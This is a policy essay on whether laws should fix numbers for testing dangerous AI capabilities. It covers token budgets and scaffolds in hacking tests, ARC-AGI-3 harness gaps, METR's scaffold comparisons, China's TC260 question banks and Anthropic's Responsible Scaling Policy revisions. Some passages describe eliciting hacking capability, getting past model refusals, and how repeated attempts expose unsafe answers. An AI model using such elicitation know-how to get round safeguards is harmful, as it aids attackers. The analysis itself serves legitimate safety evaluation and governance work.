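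Some of their examples isolate the gain better than others. For inference, they cite a technique that raised a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to the level of larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which outperformed Gemini 3 on several benchmarks while using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. That compares two different models, so the extra tokens may not explain all of the difference. For systems, they cite Big Sleep, a Google agent that found a previously unknown software vulnerability in 2024, and a scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code in 2025. Both show what people have achieved with a scaffold, but neither includes a score for the same model without one.

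The evidence for asset gain is weaker than it looks. Goemans and colleagues, citing Davidson and colleagues, write that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation. The closest match in that survey is a gain on two mathematics benchmarks equivalent to increasing training computation more than 2,000 times. It came from fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific text, then having it answer each question many times and submit the most common answer. Neither step needs a restricted asset, and the repeated answering counts as an inference gain under Goemans and colleagues' own definitions. The cleaned data alone gave a gain equivalent to more than 67 times the training computation. The thousandfold figure therefore does not show that a state with secret data could get far more from a model than an ordinary tester could, though this may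 well be true. Goemans and colleagues concede that the size of the effect is very hard to estimate.

### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize published both scores together in September 2026. The lower score came from its Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface. The higher score came from its Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model use memory features designed by its developer. For Astra, these were the retained reasoning and condensed history described earlier.

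OpenAI had explained in July why those features matter. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. (OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.) Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a larger jump for Claude Opus 5, from an official 30.16% to 99.95%, but the higher score comes from the vendor's own unverified test.

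ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness, and how much the level mattered depended on the harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum, so a regulator would have had good reason to fix the effort level. In the Provider Adapter, all six scores were within 3.2 points of one another. This makes it difficult to update a rule one figure at a time, because changing one setting can change how much another matters.

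Because the two scores were published together, the dates around them give only a rough idea of how quickly elicitation improved. ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, OpenAI published its objection on 29 July, and ARC Prize reported results from the second harness in September. A rule that had named the official harness in March would have been visibly inadequate within about four months. But when OpenAI ran the July test, it was already using both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, so the official test lacked a method that was in everyday use. As with InterCode, some of the apparently rapid progress in elicitation may reflect testers' delay in using methods that already existed.

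### Token budgets in hacking tests

The best evidence for premise 2 comes from token budgets, because AISI has tested models from different dates at several budgets. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published the comparison of older and newer models mentioned in the last section. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both let the models condense their history so that long runs would not overflow their memory. According to AISI, newer models began making better use of large budgets in November 2025.

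The token limits needed to see everything a model can do have kept rising. In April 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, and the model was still improving when it reached the limit. McFadyen and colleagues tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on one of those networks, which levelled off before 100 million tokens, at a high but imperfect average. The newer version was also the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks, including one that the earlier version had failed to complete. That improvement came from the model, since the token limit was already high. On AISI's 71 shorter hacking tasks, all ten models in McFadyen and colleagues' data were still improving at 50 million tokens.

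It is possible to make a rough estimate of how fast a fixed token limit ages from AISI's 80% time horizons. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The trend at 50 million tokens, about 60% steeper, would mean a doubling every 2.9 months or so. If h₂.₅ and h₅₀ are the horizons at the two limits, then after t months

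h₅₀ / h₂.₅ grows by a factor of 2^(0.6t / 4.7)

which doubles about every eight months. At the frontier the ratio is now about seven, or 14 hours against two. On these figures it would have been about three and a half only eight months earlier, and a drafter who keeps the lower limit should expect it to double again by the middle of next year.

This calculation is crude, because the 4.7 months and the 60% come from different periods and AISI tested only hacking tasks. Still, each pair of horizons compares the same models at two budgets, and the pairs cover about a year of releases, so the calculation comes closer to a measured rate of ageing than anything else in the literature. The rate describes what happens as new models arrive and does not show that testers keep finding ways to get more out of an old model. A rule on testing has to work for new models anyway, so this distinction matters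 less to a drafter than to a researcher.

Newer models also use tokens more efficiently, so a fixed token limit goes out of date somewhat more slowly. On four of six benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues found that later models needed fewer output tokens for the tasks they could solve, with the largest reduction on the hacking tasks. A 2026 model can therefore do more within a limit of 2.5 million tokens than a 2025 model could. The ratio of horizons has still grown, because the new models can use large token limits to finish tasks that older models could not do at all.

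The record for mathematics is similar but shorter. The first scaffold for FrontierMath, in 2024, allowed 100,000 tokens. By 2025 a common allowance was one million, and in 2026 McFadyen and colleagues raised it to ten million. Scores for the two oldest of their six models levelled off early, while scores for the later ones mostly kept improving up to larger budgets. With so few models, this pattern is suggestive at best.

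AISI and Irregular propose checking whether a limit is too low by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. At a small budget, the cost per success is very high because there are few successes. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go into attempts that can no longer succeed. The budget with the lowest cost per success is roughly how much is worth spending on that model and those tasks. It has to be found again for each model, which is awkward for a rule that sets a single number.

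### Where more effort made little difference

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, found much less benefit from better scaffolds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out its usual measure, a time horizon like AISI's but for software tasks and a 50% success rate. Many programmers suspected that METR's figures were too low because it used its own general-purpose scaffolds. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, are heavily developed commercial products, each tuned to its own company's models.

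METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) tested the suspicion. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple ReAct loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a more elaborate METR scaffold in which copies of the model propose and rate each action. It then resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

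METR checked whether the token budget explained the lack of improvement. Opus 4.5 had started with eight million tokens, and its results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, so METR repeated the test with 32 million. The time horizon barely changed. The transcripts suggested another reason. Commercial scaffolds are designed for a person to check in from time to time, and in these tests nobody did. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering the user further help. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its to-do list to the end even after it was clear that the plan was poor.

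A forum post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that Claude Code and Codex produced much of the recent gain in practical ability and that METR's chart misses it. METR replied in the comments that it had tested both products, along with other scaffolds, and conceded that its margins of error are large. The post may be right about everyday programming, where a person checks on the model's work. METR has the better evidence on unattended tasks. Neither these tests nor its earlier checks, which began with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, found a major improvement, though METR could easily miss a modest one with such large margins of error. METR also admits that it adapted the commercial scaffolds roughly, and that a version of GPT-5 made for Codex might have done better with that scaffold.

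METR's result probably differs from the ARC-AGI-3 result because the weaker harness in ARC Prize's comparison discarded the model's hidden reasoning, while the stronger one kept it. The scaffolds METR compared were all competent at keeping an agent working. It seems that a scaffold has to reach a certain standard, and that refinements beyond it often add little. Turtayev and colleagues found something similar on InterCode, where ReAct brought a large gain and a more complicated method, which explored several courses of action at once, did no better.

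Some evidence suggests that stronger models need less help of this sort. In the plain InterCode set-up, o1-preview solved nearly twice as many puzzles as GPT-4o. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. Yet the harness still lowered Astra's score by 37 points, so a strong model can remain badly under-elicited. Goemans and colleagues suggest that simple aids become less useful as models improve, while complex systems with several agents and many tools may become more useful. METR's results fit the first suggestion. For the second, Goemans and colleagues cite the state-sponsored group's Claude Code scaffold, but a single case without a control can't establish a trend.

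*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that larger token budgets bring diminishing returns and eventually a plateau in every release period it examines. Making up for a tenfold reduction in training computation takes about 25 times as much computation at the time of use. An attacker who lets a weak model run longer therefore needs far more computation to catch up with a stronger one. These findings are compatible with AISI's results, because each new generation of models can plateau at a larger budget than the last. Whether a fixed limit is still adequate depends on whether the plateau has moved past the number in the rule.

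In some fields, larger budgets have raised scores very little. McFadyen and colleagues found small gains on software engineering, where evaluators already allow millions of tokens, and almost none on medical questions. *Beyond Success Rate* reports that, within computer security, success at attacking rose steadily with spending, but on defensive tasks the strongest models were close to their best after about 20 tool calls. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheaper model, made more than 100 calls and still levelled off at a lower score.

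### How fast each figure ages

Token budgets for long hacking tasks go out of date fastest. On the estimate above, the share of a model's ability that a small fixed limit hides changes noticeably within a year, so a statute that set the limit at 2.5 million tokens would need revising about once a year. Limits for expert mathematics may go out of date at a similar pace, though the evidence is thinner. A limit for defensive security tasks or medical questions could probably last longer, if it was set at a sensible level to begin with.

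Some parts of a scaffold go out of date faster than others. The basic ReAct loop was public by March 2023, and both METR and McFadyen and colleagues still used versions of it in 2026. The rules for what the model remembers between steps have changed much faster, and they accounted for the difference in scores on ARC-AGI-3. Prompting methods seem to go out of date at a rate somewhere in between, since worked examples went from recommended to harmful over a few years. If a rule must name a scaffold, it would be safer to fix the loop and leave memory and context to the tester.

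A required number of attempts probably goes out of date slowly, although the right number differs widely by task. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers within one run, three submissions were enough for 90% of the gain on FrontierMath, but Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions in many subjects, took 12 or 13. Telling the model whether each answer was right raised the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 9.3 points to 25.2, so a rule that set the number of submissions but not the feedback would leave out the more important choice. As the last section noted, independent attempts also appear to help newer models less, so a test that uses an old number is more likely to waste money than to miss a capability.

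There is no time series for the remaining settings. Wei and colleagues used eight GPU-hours for fine-tuning and Wallace and colleagues used far more compute, but each is a single observation, and they used different models for different aims, so the two can't show a trend. The number of test questions and the hours that specialists spend are no better documented. None of these studies follows elicitation in biology over time either, although a model's ability to help a novice make a pathogen is one of the main things that lawmakers want tests to detect.

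## Fixed test numbers already tried in China and by AI companies

Chinese standard-setters and the AI company Anthropic have both put fixed numbers into their testing rules. The Chinese numbers have stayed almost the same since 2024, while Anthropic dropped or relaxed three of its first four within 13 months. Both cases are imperfect evidence on the argument against fixed mandates, because the Chinese tests concern forbidden content instead of capability, and Anthropic could rewrite its own rules. They are still better evidence than invented clauses, because people have had to work with these numbers.

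### The Chinese question banks

In February 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which covers companies that offer generative AI to the public. The requirements support government measures under which companies file their services with the authorities. A company that files a service assesses it against the requirements, or hires an outside agency to do so, and submits a report. If the company does the assessment itself, at least three people in senior positions must sign the report.

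The company first builds a bank of test questions. TC260 asks for at least 2,000, covering 31 risks. Seventeen concern "socialist core values" and discrimination, and each needs at least 50 questions. The other 14, which include defamation, leaked trade secrets and unreliable medical information, need at least 20 each. These minimums total 1,130, so the company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. It should update the bank at least once a month.

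The company then draws at least 1,000 questions at random, puts them to the model and has people check the answers. It repeats this with a keyword search instead of people, then with a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories. Each time, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

A separate test covers refusals. The company draws at least 300 questions from a bank of questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The company draws another 300 from a bank of questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, health and occupations, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these. Without that limit, a company could pass by making its model refuse nearly everything.

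### How binding the numbers are

TC260 uses "shall" for binding provisions and "should" for recommended ones. A company that ignores a recommendation in the chapters on data, models, safety measures and question banks can still report that it meets the requirements in full. Both the 2,000 questions and the monthly update are recommendations. Under the vaguer binding provisions, the question bank "shall be comprehensive" and the company shall update it "in a timely manner".

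The pass rates are binding. The sample sizes seem to be binding too, because they appear in the chapter on assessment, which the exemption for recommendations does not cover. A company with 1,200 questions could therefore pass, while one with 800 would have too few to draw the sample, so the real minimum is nearer 1,000 than 2,000. An inspector might disagree, because the assessment chapter also requires the company to build a question bank that meets the earlier chapter's requirements, and these may or may not include its recommendations.

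TC260 also allows for measures that are inconsistent with the document but achieve the same safety effect. A company using such measures must explain them in detail and prove that they work, but it must still mark the provision "does not conform" and conclude overall that it meets the requirements only in part. TC260 does not specify how the authorities should treat such a report.

A clause like this would be useful in an elicitation mandate, but a developer with a better method would look worse on paper than a competitor that followed the old one. If lawmakers want developers to volunteer better methods, they should give a full pass to any developer that proves its method is at least as good as the old one.

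### The national standard of 2025

In April 2025 the Chinese authorities issued a national standard based on the TC260 document, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025, twenty months after TC260 published its version. The numbers in the two documents are nearly identical, but most of them appear in a different place in the national standard.

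| Figure | TC260 document, 2024 | National standard, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the main question bank | 2,000, recommended | 2,000, in a reference appendix |
| Questions for each risk | 50 for 17 risks and 20 for 14, recommended | Same, in the appendix |
| Updates to the bank | Monthly, recommended | Monthly, in the appendix |
| Sample for unsafe content | 1,000 for each of three ways of checking | 1,000 for each of two ways of checking, in the appendix |
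| Answers free of listed risks | At least 90%, binding | At least 90%, in the main text |
| Questions to refuse | 300 sampled, at least 95% refused, binding | Same, in the appendix |
| Questions to answer | 300 sampled, at most 5% refused, binding | Same, in the appendix |

The main text now sets the required result, and the appendix describes one way to measure it. A note beside the 90% figure refers readers to the appendix for the method, so inspectors will probably use that method. The main text gives no percentage for refusals, but requires the model to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. The list of 31 risks, a binding appendix in 2024, is now only for reference.

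Moving the counts out of the main text made them less binding. It did not necessarily make them quicker to change, because the appendix is part of the same national standard. (An annex that a regulator can revise separately is a different arrangement, and a later section deals with it.)

The standard also calls for the question bank to cover every kind of output a service produces, such as text, images, audio and video, and every language it supports. A service with four kinds of output and two languages has eight combinations. If the company divides 2,000 questions evenly, each combination gets 250, or about eight for each risk. The same 2,000 questions therefore test each combination much less thoroughly than they would test a chatbot that writes only Chinese text.

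The fact that the counts stayed the same does not show that they were high enough. TC260 gave no reasoning for 2,000 or 1,000 that could be checked against later experience. A better check would be to measure how often users later got services that had passed to produce the listed content. If the failures were mostly on subjects with few questions, the counts would be too low, but if they were on subjects with many questions, the problem would be the questions or how testers asked them.

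The counts might last partly because of the monthly update, which lets companies replace stale questions without anyone amending the figure. The standard's main text also mentions, as one possible safety measure, a continuously updated bank of questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs". A question that no longer causes such outputs would not belong in that bank, however many questions the bank contained.

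### What a 90% pass rate can hide

Sampling error is a small problem in these tests. If a model answers 90% of questions safely, the margin of error for a random sample of 1,000 is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

or about 1.9 percentage points either way, at the usual 95% level of confidence. For 300 refusal questions and a rate of 95%, the margin is about 2.5 points. A model that answers only 88% of questions safely would reach 90% in a single sample of 1,000 about 3% of the time. As a measure of performance on the bank, then, the sample is adequate.

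Averaging the results is a bigger problem. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains only 20 on defamation, a random half of the bank will include about ten of them. A model that defames someone in all ten answers loses only about one percentage point. If other subjects had equally few questions, a model could fail completely on ten of the 31 subjects and still score about 90%.

The test also puts each question in the sample to the model only once, and a user can ask again. If a model gives an unsafe answer with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in k attempts is

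1 − (1 − p)^k

If a failure appears in 2% of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The model would score about 98% on the official test.

The next table compares three invented models. It gives the share of questions on which each produces at least one unsafe answer.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 2% of the time on every question | 2% | 18% | 64% |
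| Unsafe 10% of the time on every question | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| Always unsafe on a tenth of the questions, never on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The last two models would get the same official score of 90%. But a persistent user could get unsafe answers to nearly every question from the model that is slightly unreliable everywhere, and to only a tenth of the questions from the model with a few specific gaps. Their developers would also need different remedies for these problems.

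To tell these models apart, the tester would have to repeat the same questions rather than add new ones. A sample of 4,000 questions would halve the margin of error but leave every number in the table unchanged. Fifty attempts at each of 1,000 questions would produce 50,000 answers. A keyword search or a classifier could check that many, but a team of human checkers would struggle.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A user who rewords the question after each refusal will probably succeed more often than the formula predicts. If the randomness in a model's answers is switched off, it may give the same reply every time, in which case repeating the question doesn't help.

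### What carries over to capability tests

The same arithmetic applies to tests for dangerous capabilities, which count successful attempts instead of unsafe answers. A model that completes an attack in 2% of attempts looks nearly harmless in a single run, but an attacker who can try 50 times will probably succeed. The averaging problem also applies. If a rule set one pass mark for the average score across hacking, biology and other subjects, safe results in most subjects could hide a dangerous result in one.

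In other respects, the Chinese tests are close to the opposite of capability elicitation. They examine a model that has learned to refuse and give it credit for refusing, while a capability tester tries to get past the refusals, as Wallace and colleagues did in biology. A model that could explain how to make a pathogen but declined to would do well on the Chinese tests. TC260 tells companies to pay attention to malware, biological and chemical weapons, and systems that replicate themselves, but it sets no test or number for any of these.

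The Chinese figures also do not specify how much effort the tester must put into each question. A company can comply by asking the model each question once, without tools, a scaffold or further training. The figures set only the breadth of a test, which is probably one of the slowest settings to go out of date. So the fact that they have lasted since 2024 is little evidence that fixed token budgets or named scaffolds would last.

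### Anthropic's first set of figures

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are voluntary policies on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic publishes a changelog with its reasons for abandoning particular figures, so its policy is a good place to look for evidence that such figures go out of date.

Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 that September, promising to test a model for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", even in the middle of training. Effective compute expresses a model's overall improvement as an amount of training computation. If better training methods make a model as good as one trained the old way with four times the computation, its effective compute has risen fourfold, even if the developer used no extra computation.

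Anthropic also promised to test every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

Anthropic set two more figures for how cautious its tests had to be. It would treat a model as dangerous if extra techniques costing less than 1% of the model's training cost could make it dangerous. It also aimed to design its tests to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still about a sixth of the level that worried the company.

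The sixfold buffer was large enough to cover fourfold growth between tests. Suppose the dangerous level is 96 units of effective compute. A sixfold buffer puts the warning level at 16. A model just under 16 at one test can grow fourfold before the next, to just under 64. The next test will then show that it has passed the warning level while it is still a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

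That margin of 1.5 gave little protection against a new elicitation method. If someone discovered a technique worth a fivefold increase in training computation just before the test, the model at 64 units would perform like one at 320. Most of the techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey were worth more than that on some tasks. Anthropic wrote that higher levels of risk might call for a larger buffer, to allow for the pace of new elicitation techniques, or for tests at every doubling of effective compute.

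The policy limited the cost to 1% but called for the best techniques that Anthropic knew of at the time of testing, including fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and prompts. New methods would therefore enter the tests without any change to the policy. This is better drafting than a clause that names a scaffold, because the techniques are the part most likely to go out of date.

The 1% figure depends on the developer's budget, when it should depend on the attacker's. For a model that cost $100 million to train, it comes to $1 million, which is about the budget of the attackers Wallace and colleagues had in mind. For a model that cost $1 billion, it comes to $10 million, although attackers don't have ten times as much to spend. For a small model, it might be less than a criminal group could easily spend.

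Version 1.0 also included a remedy for tests that turned out to be too weak, and the remedy did not depend on a number. If Anthropic discovered that its tests had failed to bring out the full capabilities of a model already on sale, and that the model could cross the danger line, it would stop offering that model to new customers and review existing uses.

### The revisions of 2024 to 2026

Anthropic replaced most of these figures in version 2.0, in October 2024, and presented the new policy as based on a year's experience of applying the old one. The detailed reasons are in the changelog, reprinted in the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

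Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. According to the changelog, the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive tests and better methods. Anthropic also dropped the 1% budget and required its testers to match the effort it expected from potential attackers. It replaced the sixfold buffer with a requirement to estimate informally how further training and research would change a model's results. It explained that specific methods "may become outdated when new research developments are introduced", and that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise buffer.

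Anthropic also stopped naming its tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed so often that having the board approve each set beforehand had become impractical. A legislature would have much more trouble keeping up than a company where a single board can agree to a change.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, kept the fourfold trigger in a weaker role, as part of a preliminary check. Anthropic would run a full assessment if automated tests in risky subjects showed a fourfold gain in effective compute over the last model fully assessed. It would also run one once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic measured those improvements in calendar time because, it said, it had no better way to estimate their effect.

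For the full assessment, version 2.1 set no elicitation budget. Researchers had to show that they could not get seriously useful help from the model when they had enough resources to judge what realistic attackers could do. They had to test versions without safety training, and to do at least basic fine-tuning so that the model followed instructions, used tools and seldom refused. This combines a standard with a short list of minimum steps that are general enough to last for some time.

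Version 3.0 followed in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer used any multiple of effective compute to decide when to test. Instead, the company promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with test results for the models it covers. It also promised that if it released a model it judged "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, it would publish an analysis of the difference, though the policy gave no figure for "significantly".

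The table shows how long each figure lasted, measured from the date the version containing it took effect to the date of the version that removed it.

| Figure | In force | Duration | Replacement | Reason in the changelog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test after a fourfold rise in effective compute | September 2023 to February 2026 | 29 months | Analysis of any "significantly more capable" model on release | None specific to this figure |
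| Test every three months | September 2023 to October 2024 | 13 months | Test after six months of improvements | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones |
| Elicitation worth up to 1% of training cost | September 2023 to October 2024 | 13 months | Match the effort expected of attackers | Specific methods may go out of date |
| Sixfold safety buffer | September 2023 to October 2024 | 13 months | Informal forecasts | The science could not support a precise figure |
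| Test after six months of improvements | October 2024 to February 2026 | 16 months | Risk Report every three to six months | None specific to this figure |
| Risk Report every three to six months | Since February 2026 | Still in force in July 2026 | | |

Anthropic issued four more revisions between February and July 2026. One figure it changed was its threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.0 set this at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic revised the definition after 37 days and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The threshold defined a dangerous level of capability, not how hard to test, and the problem was finding a definition that matched what Anthropic meant. But these revisions show how fast an organization can amend its own figures when only its chief executive,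 a responsible officer and a board need to agree.

### Whether the figures aged or became inconvenient

Anthropic's reasons are consistent with two explanations. The figures may have gone out of date, as the argument against fixed mandates predicts, or Anthropic may have found them inconvenient to meet and replaced them with promises that are easier to keep.

The 1% budget is the best evidence that fixed figures go out of date, because Anthropic itself gave that reason after trying to apply the budget for a year. But the changelog contains no example of a capability that a 1% budget missed. A stronger objection is that the budget was based on the developer's spending instead of the attacker's, but this was true from the first day, so it doesn't show that the figure went out of date. Nor does the sixfold buffer show this, if the science could never support it.

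Anthropic seems to have changed the interval between tests from three months to six because testing every three months was inconvenient. Rapid improvement in elicitation would have been a reason to test more often, and in 2023 Anthropic had expected that greater risk might require more frequent tests. A longer interval also leaves more time for a test result to become misleading. On the previous section's rough estimate for hacking, the ratio between what a model can do with a large token budget and with a small one grows by about 30% in three months and about 70% in six.

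Even so, Anthropic may have been right. Testers who must start again every three months have little time to develop better methods. AISI needed two months just to standardise its elicitation methods. Two thorough tests a year could well reveal more than four hurried ones. Anthropic would have to publish comparable results from both schedules, and the effort that went into each, to settle the question.

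The fourfold trigger is the hardest to judge. There was a good technical case for dropping it, though Anthropic did not give this as its reason. Effective compute leaves out gains from scaffolds and larger token budgets, and in 2025 Anthropic still had no way to include them. A model could therefore become much more useful to an attacker without setting off a trigger based on training progress.

The reasons it did give for version 3.0 were broader. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) cited what it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years. The policy itself stresses competition: if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. This argument explains why Anthropic would loosen a commitment to hold back a dangerous model, but not why it would stop counting effective compute.

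Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave his personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. This weakens the policy as evidence about how fixed figures go out of date, because a company that can change a figure whenever it likes may do so long before the figure stops working, or for reasons unrelated to whether it works.

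Anthropic did not replace any of its testing figures with a clearly stricter one. It doubled one interval and turned the other figures into matters of judgement. If age were the only problem, it would probably have replaced at least some old figures with new ones, such as a budget of 2% or a buffer of ten. This is some evidence that the figures were also inconvenient, but it is not decisive, because Schuett and colleagues also recommend broad principles for testing at this stage, for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's workload. Anthropic acknowledges that flexibility has a drawback, because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

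In July 2026, Anthropic's policy still contained many fixed numbers, but they concerned procedure. Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months, covering the state of affairs no more than 30 days earlier, and share the unredacted text with at least 200 employees. External reviewers have 30 days to comment. Anthropic kept some of these numbers and added others, which suggests it did not simply dislike fixed numbers. A deadline seems to remain meaningful when testing methods change, while a figure for how hard to test may not.

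Company policies are also biased evidence on this question. Developers have little reason to complain about an outdated requirement that is too lenient, but they will soon notice one that is expensive to meet, whether or not it still works. The figures they publicly revise will therefore tend to be the expensive ones, and some of those they leave alone may be badly out of date.

The same bias could explain why the Chinese counts have lasted. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei's cloud business, which all offer AI services, helped draft both the TC260 document and the national standard. For firms of that size, 2,000 questions and a few samples of 1,000 cost little, so they had no strong reason to ask for lower numbers and even less reason to ask for higher ones.

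## Expiry dates and compulsory reviews

Developers rarely complain that a test is too easy, so lawmakers may want to set a date by which someone must review it. Under a sunset clause, the rule lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) note that such clauses were in high demand during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments wanted to show that emergency restrictions would not outlast the emergency. Under a review clause, someone must re-examine the rule by a set date, but the rule stays in force meanwhile. Lawmakers can also make the test result expire instead of the rule, so that a developer has to test the model again after, say, a year.

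### What each date does to a stale token budget

In the earlier invented example, a rule fixes the budget at 10 million tokens. The official score stays at 30%, while the score an outsider could get passes the 50% danger line in month 15.

If the rule has a two-year sunset, the official pass is wrong for nine months before the rule expires. The legislature then has to choose between a new budget, the old budget and no budget. If the rule has a two-year review clause instead, the reviewer reports in month 24 that the budget is 16 times too small, but it stays at 10 million until someone amends it. A busy legislature can leave it there for years.

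An expiry date on the result does even less on its own. If results are valid for a year, the developer retests the model in months 12 and 24 with the prescribed 10 million tokens and gets 30% both times. Retesting can reveal changes to the model but not a fault in the test.

The expiry date becomes useful if testers must use the best methods known on the day of the test. The same model would then score 46% in month 12 and 62% in month 24, so the first result, a pass, would be wrong for nine months before the retest. If results were valid for only six months, the model would be retested in month 18 and score 54%, and the pass would be wrong for only three months. As long as testers keep up with the best methods, a wrong pass cannot last longer than the interval between tests. Anthropic's first policy combined regular retesting with current methods.

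### The case for letting rules lapse

Temporary laws are old and common. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) gives examples from Elizabethan England to the USA PATRIOT Act. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this limit because it would oblige Congress to debate the need for an army, and vote on it in public, at least every two years.

Gersen argues that lawmakers who respond to a new risk know little about it and will probably make mistakes. If the law expires, they have to decide again when they know more and any public panic has had time to fade. He would make temporary laws the norm where uncertainty is high. Where the first decision was probably right, an expiry date adds little and gives opponents another chance to defeat the law. Uncertainty is high for token budgets in hacking tests, since a figure chosen today will very likely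 be wrong in two years.

He also argues that sunsets can make companies more honest. Companies often know more than legislators and may hide whatever hurts their case. A company may need to persuade legislators only once if a law is permanent, but if the law expires every few years, the company has to come back, and legislators can punish it for having misled them. The argument fits AI testing well, because developers usually know their own models best. But to discover that a developer misled them, legislators need an outside tester who can get a higher score from the model than the developer reported.

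Sofia Ranchordás, a legal scholar, recommends sunset clauses for fast-moving technologies in *The Innovation State* (2015), because rules about them easily become obsolete. She also recommends experimental regulations, which apply for a limited time so that regulators can learn from them. A regulator might, for instance, have some developers test with 10 million tokens and others with 100 million, then compare the results before setting the required number. In *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (2021), Ranchordás warns that governments often design these experiments badly, which causes methodological and legal problems. If every developer in the trial tested with the same number of tokens, the legislature would learn very little about what testing with more would have found.

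### Whether renewal brings fresh evidence

In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) draws on American tax law to argue that expiry dates do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. In the early 1990s, fewer than two dozen tax provisions had expiry dates, most of them minor. About a decade later there were more than a hundred, including some of the largest tax cuts in American history. Kysar blames the increase on economic pressures and budget rules that make a temporary tax cut look cheap. Congress was therefore using expiry dates for reasons that had little to do with learning. At the end of 2010, it renewed several of the most important provisions.

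Gersen's examples are mixed. Congress extended a tax credit for employers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring, and it has renewed other laws by changing only the date. But it let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992, and it made extensive changes to the Superfund programme, which cleans up toxic waste, when reauthorising it in 1986. Gersen knew of no comprehensive study that compared temporary and permanent laws, and he concluded only that the quality of debates over whether to renew a law varies a great deal.

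*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models renewal as depending on the permanent policy that would apply if the temporary one lapsed, and on whether certain key legislators can accept that policy. Suppose a rule requiring 10 million tokens is about to lapse and the permanent law requires no testing. Legislators who want some testing will vote to renew the outdated figure because they prefer a poor test to none, so renewal isn't evidence that anyone has checked the figure. If the permanent law still required developers to test properly, the same legislators could safely let the figure lapse.

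The best empirical evidence on sunsets, Jones and Quandt (2025), covers American states from 1963 to 2022 but doesn't measure renewal directly. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* describes the design, which separates sunsets on agencies, sunsets on rules and sunsets run by the executive branch. The main method, difference-in-differences, compares how states changed after they adopted a sunset with how other states changed over the same period. A second method compares each adopting state with a weighted mix of other states.

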